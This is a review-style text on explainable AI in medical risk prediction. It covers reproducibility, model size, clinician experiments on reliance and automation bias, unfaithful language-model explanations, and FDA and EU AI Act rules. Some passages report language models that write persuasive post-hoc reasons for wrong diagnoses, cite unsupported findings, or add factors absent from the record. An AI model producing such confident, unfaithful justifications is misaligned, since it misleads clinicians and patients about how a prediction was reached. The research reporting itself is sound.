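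The hospital's own server is better for privacy because the records never leave the building, but the hospital must protect the server itself. A cloud service sends scans and records to another company, so the hospital needs encryption and a contract on storage and access. In federated learning, a compromise for training, each site trains on its own patients and shares only the model's weights. *Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction* used this method with three research groups, whose GPUs had between 11 and 48 GB of memory. The researchers packaged their programs with the exact software versions in a Docker image, which lets another computer recreate the same software environment. The image doesn't fix the type of GPU, so the last digits of the results can still differ.

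Version control is also easier on a server the hospital runs. A cloud provider can replace the GPU, update a library or switch to a new model at a time the hospital didn't choose. A contract can require notice and continued access to the old version, and the log should store the version number with every score. Exact repetition is difficult but possible with language models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that special routines can give identical results if the model, software and device all stay the same, which is easier to arrange on the hospital's own server than on a large shared service.

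### When a smaller model serves all three aims

For tables with a few well-chosen features, a small model can be explainable and repeatable while needing little computing. Logistic regression fitted by a deterministic procedure doesn't depend on a random seed, its terms serve as its explanation, and it needs no special hardware. Miller and Blume argue that when models are about equally accurate, the stability of individual predictions should be a main reason for choosing between them. In the lymphoma study described earlier, Tomasson and Westerkull also found that explanations were more stable for the models that used clinical facts than for the model that used scans.

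A small model can still give unstable predictions. The model whose estimates for one patient ranged from 0% to 80% was a logistic regression with eight features, but it was trained on too few patients. A deterministic procedure would have reproduced its 20% estimate on every run without fixing that instability.

A larger network can be more stable on images. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two sizes of the same CNN, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On breast ultrasound and retinal scans, the larger one was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and its copies disagreed about fewer images. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and stability hardly changed, so the extra computing brought almost no benefit.

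Mammography models can use less computing without losing accuracy. *Mamadino* (Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug, 2026) uses images of 512 by 512 pixels, about 13 times fewer pixels than Mirai needs, and was trained on a single GPU. At a British screening site that had supplied no training data, it predicted cancer over three years with an AUC of 0.677, compared with 0.676 for Mirai. Its networks have many more layers than Mirai's, so it reduces computing by less than it reduces the number of pixels. About 96% of its training images came from Hologic machines, so its accuracy on new scanners is uncertain. It also still needs a separate method to explain its scores.

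AsymMirai needs no separate explanation method, because its box comes out of the same calculation as the score. The box requires no sampling and hardly any extra computing, and running the model twice on the same images should put it in the same place. The drawback is that AsymMirai is less accurate.

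## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful and repeatable explanation helps a patient only if it improves her doctor's decisions. Researchers test this by giving clinicians cases with known answers, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation of it. In several experiments, explanations added little or no benefit over the prediction alone. They seemed to help radiologists in one experiment, but in another they made lay people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

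### Trust, confidence, accuracy and reliance

These experiments measure different things, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in another. Accuracy is how often a decision is right, or how close an estimate is to the truth. Confidence is how sure the clinician is of her decision, and trust is her attitude to the model. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from reliance, which is how far the model changes what she does. A clinician can distrust a model and still move her estimate towards the model's.

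They measure reliance with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 20 weeks. The model estimates 26 weeks, and she settles on 24. The ratio is −4/−6, or 0.67, so she moved two-thirds of the way to the model's estimate. If the true age is 25 weeks, the model was closer than her first estimate, and Nicolson and colleagues call her move appropriate reliance. If the true age is 21 weeks, she moved to a worse estimate, which is over-reliance. Staying at 20 when the true age is 25 would be under-reliance.

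This definition compares the model with the same clinician's unaided judgment, so nobody has to decide how large an error makes a model "wrong". But even the smallest shift towards the model's prediction counts as reliance, and the clinician can't know which kind of reliance she is showing until the true answer is available.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus from images of its head. Each judged 65 images three times, with at least a day between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

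The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Practice may also account for some of it, because everyone went through the rounds in the same order. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions.

The effect varied widely between participants. Between the second and third rounds, error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Some of these changes came from following the model more or less closely. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of the images without explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations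 "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third participant's error also fell by 7.1 days, although they agreed with the model hardly more often than before. They mentioned that the explanations showed where to look.

Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, though those who improved tended to rate the explanations as helpful afterwards. Ten participants are too few to detect a small average benefit. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they aren't trained to judge gestational age by eye.

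Larger experiments on other tasks have found a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three displays among 121 participants. One showed only how well the model performs in general, another showed how much each feature contributed, and the third showed similar cases. Participants caught 60% to 62% of the infections whichever display they saw, compared with 10% when they used a traditional prediction rule.

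*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports a larger test with 153 primary care physicians. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: the model's prediction and confidence alone, or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a short text by a language model giving reasons for the diagnosis.

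Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by about 25.8 percentage points and the language-model text by 17.7. The difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the study doesn't establish that the text was worse than the bare prediction, but it gives no sign that it was better. Across all four displays, about a third of the physicians' first diagnoses were right, although the model was right on roughly 79% of the images. When Xu and colleagues counted all three diagnoses, accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Many physicians apparently added the model's answer to their list without putting it first.

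### An experiment in which explanations helped

The main evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. About a quarter of the radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, in one of three formats. The short answer gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The list gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis with a detailed argument, and was about three times as long as the short answer.

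| Format of the advice | Cases on which the advice was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the short answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

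However, the step-by-step advice was right 80% of the time and the short answer 75%. Asking a language model to reason in steps changes its diagnosis as well as its explanation, so the experiment tested the effects of both at once. The 5-point difference comes from a single case. If the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, that case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the better diagnoses. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They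 note that this analysis excludes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points, with an interval that included zero. The reasoning may well have helped, but its effect apart from the better diagnoses is uncertain.

### When the model is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and it is most harmful when the suggestion is wrong. Proponents of explanations often argue that explanations protect against this bias, because a clinician who can see bad reasoning can reject the conclusion.

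*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested that argument in an experiment. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of them received image-based explanations along with the model's decisions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. The explanations did not undo the harm from the biased model.

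The faults were visible in those explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why a patient can't breathe. A clinician looking at a single patient has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the model is at fault, and make the diagnosis without it.

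Xu and colleagues measured the same bias in 623 lay people, who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, chosen so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to or took from participants' accuracy.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
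| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also hurt most when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad. Three dermatologists rated the explanations beforehand. When the model was right, even poorly rated texts from the language model persuaded lay people more than poorly rated heatmaps or similar images did.

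The overall gain depends on how often the model is right, which the researchers fixed at 83%. For the language-model text, the gain is 0.83 × 13.4 − 0.17 × 21.1, or about 7.5 points. If the two effects stayed the same with a worse model, the gain would shrink to about 3 points at 70% and disappear at about 61%. This average weights all errors equally, but most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and wrongly reassuring someone about a melanoma does far more harm than prompting an unnecessary appointment.

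The primary care physicians lost almost no accuracy when the model was wrong, whichever display they had. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation of why they differed from lay people, which is that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. That account is plausible, but the results support it less firmly than they seem to, because the physicians got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right on their own and so had very little accuracy to lose, while lay people started at 69.7%.

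A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues found that the students were more likely to be "deferential", meaning that they were right on some cases where the model was right and on none where it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that resistance to errors grows with clinical experience. But a student who didn't know the answers to the two or three cases the model got wrong would fit the definition without copying the model. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, and students would be expected to show more of both.

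Spitzer and colleagues found that when both the AI's diagnosis and its reasoning were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list of five, 30.4% with the step-by-step format, and 30.6% with the short answer, which offered hardly any reasoning to examine. These results are better read as evidence that the list did harm than as evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors, which is what Spitzer and colleagues conclude. They suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering a sixth.

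Flawed reasoning did not make the radiologists less likely to match the model's correct diagnosis either. With the step-by-step format, they matched it in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was right and in 94.0% when it was wrong. These figures include cases where a radiologist would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Nicolson and colleagues avoid that problem by recording the clinician's first estimate before showing them the model's.

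### Seeing the model's answer first

In the dermatology experiments, half of the participants judged each image on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer. The other half first judged it with the answer visible, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

The order did seem to affect deference. Among physicians shown language-model explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 points higher when the AI came first. This was the largest increase for any display, and it occurred in the group that had otherwise resisted wrong advice. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to about four people. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant.

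Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their data support this as a precaution against deferring to the AI, but not as a way to raise average accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis.

### Whether a language model's explanation describes the computation

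Plain English text is the easiest kind of explanation for a clinician to read. How closely it reflects the model's calculation depends on how the developer produced it, and the experiments used three different methods.

In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images to make the diagnoses. They then gave the photograph and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's weights or internal numbers, so its text could only give reasons for the label, not describe how the classifier had reached it. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text supported the error with the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and the researchers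 had taught the lay participants to look for it. According to Xu and colleagues, the texts rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present.

In the radiology study, the same language model produced both the diagnosis and the reasons. A language model calculates each word from the words before it, so reasons written first can influence the diagnosis. But in the step-by-step example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the model gives its diagnosis, a cancer that had spread from the eye, in the first sentence, so the reasons that follow cannot have contributed to it. One of those reasons appears under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description gives no laboratory result and says only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found such explanations to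 be unfaithful to the model's decision.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a third arrangement. In AICare, a system that estimates risks from health records, a recurrent network calculates the risk and gives each feature an importance score, and a separate language model summarizes the main findings. The summary can be no more faithful to the network's calculation than the importance scores, which come from attention weights, a disputed source of explanations. The language model can also add mistakes. One chief physician noticed that the summary listed digestive disease as a factor for a patient whose record showed none.

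The masking tests used on heatmaps could be adapted to text explanations. A developer could change a fact the explanation cites, such as the patient's age, and check whether the prediction changes. None of these three studies reports such a test on its language-model explanations.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because a doctor can check its claims about the patient without knowing whether the model used them. For example, a radiologist who reads that there are masses in the liver can look for them on the scan. But the text is one-sided, because the language model was asked to support a diagnosis. A text that also listed the findings against that diagnosis would be a better check.

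### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Explanations raise trust and confidence more reliably than they raise accuracy. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies and found that explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but often also increased the mental effort that clinicians needed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, when it explained its decisions. However, an eye-tracking follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy.

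Results on trust are less uniform. Clinicians in the fetal age study became slightly more confident in each round, but their trust in the model didn't rise when they saw explanations, and if anything it fell. On average, they rated their agreement with using such software in their own practice 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 after it.

The AICare study shows that clinicians' confidence and accuracy don't always change together. The system plots a patient's risk over time and ranks features, such as blood albumin or potassium, by importance. Clinicians can click on a feature to see its history. Zhu and colleagues asked 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists, including nurses and students, to judge ten patients each, five with the system and five with an ordinary table of the same data. They estimated the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients, or the risk of premature birth.

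With AICare, clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and their reported mental workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100. Both changes were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital, where it rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619).

Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians in that group and fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior ones. Neither change was significant, and the juniors' decline amounts to two more wrong answers, since three people with five patients each make 15 judgments per condition. These results are too weak to show that the system helps experts and misleads beginners. The scoring is also crude for a risk estimate, because Zhu and colleagues counted any estimate below 50% as wrong if the patient died,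 although some patients at a true risk of 40% do die.

Screen recordings give better evidence that senior and junior clinicians worked differently. Among the 12 clinicians with usable recordings, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. The seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current values. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the model's logic and the juniors as using the display mainly to organise their own analysis. They warn that juniors could come to accept the output without checking it.

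Clinicians checked whether the listed features made medical sense. One kidney specialist, who usually watched albumin and potassium, said that the system's emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH "opened up my thinking". A chief physician lost trust when the system gave a high rank to a blood marker that she considered irrelevant in that context. Both reactions are reasonable, but the clinicians were judging how plausible the explanation was, not how faithful it was to the model.

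Greater confidence helps patients only if clinicians are more confident when they are right. Among the primary care physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 with the language-model texts. The texts still strengthened this link when the model was wrong, while the other displays weakened it. Xu and colleagues think that the physicians were wary of the texts and so thought harder. Among lay people, however, the texts weakened the link when the model was wrong.

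A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. An explanation that helps her recognize her uncertainty could therefore be worthwhile even if it left the number of correct first diagnoses unchanged. The experiment didn't test whether physicians acted on their doubts in these ways.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies disappears when the results are compared against the same baseline. The 12.2-point gain for radiologists is relative to working without AI, so it includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. The comparable figure in the fetal age study is the fall in error from 23.5 to 14.3 days, and the prediction alone accounted for most of that. The effect of the explanation itself is the difference between showing the prediction with it and showing the prediction alone. Measured that way, the gains range from none to the radiologists'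 7.2 points.

The accuracy gap between the clinician and the model also matters. When the model is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise accuracy, even if the explanation is uninformative. This was true for lay people looking at moles and for sonographers judging age by eye. When the two are about equally accurate, following the model more often gains little, and an explanation has to help the clinician choose between her own answer and the model's. An experiment with a strong model can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look informative. Jabbour and colleagues showed the difference by including models that were wrong in a consistent way.

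Chance accounts for some of the variation. Most of the studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 25 clinicians, and with ten or sixteen participants, one or two people who respond unusually can change the average. The review of imaging methods rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

The most useful difference for a designer is whether clinicians could check the explanation against something they knew. The step-by-step texts referred to findings that a radiologist could look up in the case description or on the scan. One sonographer wrote that the fetal age model had used an area of the image that "you cannot analyse" with the naked eye. The lay people could read the description of a mole's border but lacked the experience to judge whether the border was abnormal.

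If this is the main reason, explanations of cancer risk scores will help a doctor more when they name something she can check, such as a widened pancreatic duct, than when they point to normal-looking breast tissue. A heatmap over such tissue may make her more confident in the score without giving her any better reason to believe it.

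## What the law requires clinicians and patients to be told

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on several conditions, including that a professional can check the reasons for the software's advice. The European Union imposes transparency duties on makers of high-risk AI systems and gives individuals some rights to an explanation.

### Four criteria for exemption in the United States

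The 21st Century Cures Act sets the criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
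3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The Act is binding and the guidance is not, but developers who ignore it risk a dispute with the regulator.

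Whether a network that reads a series of results can be exempt depends partly on whether the series counts as medical information or a pattern. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can be exempt, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours cannot. FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. Haemoglobin results from visits months apart would probably count as medical information, but the guidance gives no minimum interval.

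The FDA interprets the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific output instead of options, which used to be a problem for risk scores. Since January 2026, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, takes this to mean that software can give a score and still qualify for lenient treatment. But such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy. Another law firm, Covington, points out that the agency has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

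### What it takes to review the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
- the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
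- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values

Under the last item, a doctor using the Transformer that reads 39 blood tests should be able to see which values were missing.

These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first so that readers aren't overloaded. It says professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline. A logistic regression can meet that expectation with its list of terms, but it is much less clear how a deep network would. Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address how AI products could satisfy the criteria.

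### Three breast cancer tools

The guidance includes two examples that concern breast cancer, and its rule on images settles the status of a third kind of tool.

| What the tool analyses | What the clinician can see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status from the medical record | The full basis for the recommendation | Can be exempt |
| The medical record, including the latest mammography report | The purpose, the users and a summary of performance, but not the inputs in detail or the key variables | Device |
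| The mammogram itself | Any explanation, however good | Device |

The first tool suggests that a doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. BRCA1 is a gene in which some inherited mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. A BRCA1 result in the record counts as medical information, but software that analyses the genetic sequence itself is a device.

The second tool lists follow-up options after a yearly mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but FDA finds three faults. The clinician cannot tell which information the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report. She does not know whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, so she cannot judge whether the results apply to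 her patients. She also does not know which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer could correct all three faults by disclosing more, without changing the algorithm.

Disclosure would not exempt the third tool from being a device, because software that takes a medical image as input is a device. Mirai and AsymMirai would both be devices, even though AsymMirai puts a box around the tissue that determined the score. The FDA examines evidence of a device's performance, but its rules for breast cancer risk software do not require an explanation of each woman's score for authorisation.

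Developers might use a gap in this boundary. The FDA generally treats an authorised device's results as medical information when the professional uses them as the device's labelling allows. A program could therefore take a woman's five-year risk from an authorised mammogram tool, combine it with her family history and recommend an MRI scan, without analysing an image itself. The program might then qualify for exemption even though nobody had explained its most important input. The fourth criterion limits this to some extent, because the professional should understand what the inputs mean.

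### Why urgent decisions do not qualify

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure. In its cardiovascular example, the same software becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in an FDA staff presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that this software fails the independent review criterion. Alarms for sepsis or stroke fail it for the same reason.

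The rule depends on how much time the user has, so even a fully readable model can fail it. The FDA would probably regard the five-factor formula for children's head injuries as a device, because doctors would use it to make quick decisions in an emergency department.

Cooley criticises the FDA's reasoning because doctors constantly make urgent decisions, and because the agency's only reference for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Newer experiments with clinicians support the concern about over-reliance, but do not establish how much worse it gets under time pressure. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", which makes the term hard to apply. A score that affects a decision within the hour clearly qualifies and a five-year cancer risk score clearly does not, but many hospital decisions fall in between.

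### Transparency and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on high-risk systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this rule covers the vast majority of AI devices, including software for diagnostic imaging and decision support. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not count as high-risk.

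Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the manufacturer, to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. Read literally, "where applicable" lets the provider of a model that gives only a percentage leave out this description, although the general duty of transparency still applies.

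Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A radiologist can always ignore a predicted five-year risk of 4.7%, but knowing when to do so is harder. Article 14 does not specify whether that takes an explanation of the individual score or only good information about when the model tends to fail.

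### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
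| AI in regulated products (Annex I), including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Risk software that a manufacturer sells as a medical device therefore has until August 2028 to comply. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up their systems for assessing products. Products already on the market at the deadline have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that this cut-off has moved with the deadline. Until then, the EU's device rules apply on their own, and they already require instructions that cover a device's purpose, intended patients and performance.

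The duties, as now written, may never apply to medical devices. The amendment lets the European Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where device law offers equivalent protection. Separately, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote in December 2026.

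### Whether a patient can demand an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are for the people who use a system, while Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of its main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, so a woman whose clinic uses ordinary risk software has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also covers only Annex III systems.

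There are exceptions, because some medical devices also have a use on the Annex III list. That list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Swedish law entitles a woman to an additional MRI scan if her two-year cancer risk is high enough. A patient who fell just short could argue that the software decided her eligibility for healthcare. The manufacturer could reply that its product is intended only to estimate risk and that the law sets the threshold. It is unclear from the article's wording which of them would be right.

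Even a patient with the right might learn little about her score. Suppose a clinic refuses her a scan because the software put her risk at 4.3% and the threshold is 5%. The clinic could explain that the score was the deciding factor and that the doctor found no other reason for a scan. This arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the score was 4.3%.

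It is also uncertain when this right takes effect. White & Case describe the postponement as limited to Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### The 2025 ruling on automated decisions

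The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different, could be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has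 to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling has limited reach in a clinic because the right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not apply when a doctor assesses the patient herself and uses the score as one consideration. It is less clear whether it applies when a clinic sends out MRI invitations based only on a score threshold. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore still apply when a doctor makes the decision but always follows the software.

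Counterfactuals also suit credit checks better than mammograms. A customer can understand that a higher income would have changed the result, but telling a woman that a different mammogram would have scored lower is of little use, because she has nothing comparable to change. The GDPR may change. The Commission has proposed amendments that were still under negotiation in 2026, according to White & Case.

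### No legal standard for faithfulness

The Court's words "actually applied" come closest to requiring that an explanation be faithful to the computation. Explanations like those in the dermatology experiment, which a language model wrote without access to the classifier's internal numbers, should fail that requirement. But the ruling includes no test for distinguishing them from faithful ones.

The American guidance has a similar gap. The developer of the second breast cancer tool could answer the complaint about key variables by adding a SHAP chart. But FDA does not specify how to treat correlated features, which comparison group to use, how closely the chart must match the model, or which list of key variables the clinician should see if two explanation methods disagree. The independent-review criterion also does not require the developer to check the explanation by randomising the network's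 weights or masking the highlighted features.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not require such tests either. The tests could still become part of European practice through the technical standards that support the Act, many of which are unfinished.

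## The steps of a second-opinion workflow

American and European rules mostly concern what a clinician must be able to learn about a risk model. Hospitals largely decide how clinicians use the score from day to day. Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes for a routine mammogram at a clinic that uses a deep learning model as a second opinion. The clinic offers an MRI scan to women with a five-year breast cancer risk of 5% or more.

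### Checking that the model fits the patient

Before the software calculates a score, someone has to check that the woman resembles the patients on whom the developer tested the model. For a mammogram model, this means checking her age, any earlier breast cancer or implants, and the make of the machine. All four views must also be present and well positioned. Software can do most of this checking automatically. Without it, a badly positioned breast or an overlooked implant can produce a high score that looks the same as any other high score.

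This patient passes, but the weight in her record is six years old, so a nurse weighs her again. If the clinic had no weight for her, a model like Mirai would estimate it from the image, and the display should mark the value as an estimate. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) advise developers to decide in advance what a system does when an input is missing. For example, a model that combines doctors' notes with measurements could use the measurements alone if the notes are missing.

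The developer has to supply the evidence for this check. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly treats this evidence as a promise. The developer states which patients and settings the model is for, then shows how well it ranks patients by risk and how accurate its percentages are in each subgroup. Kelly concedes that some subgroups will be too small to analyse.

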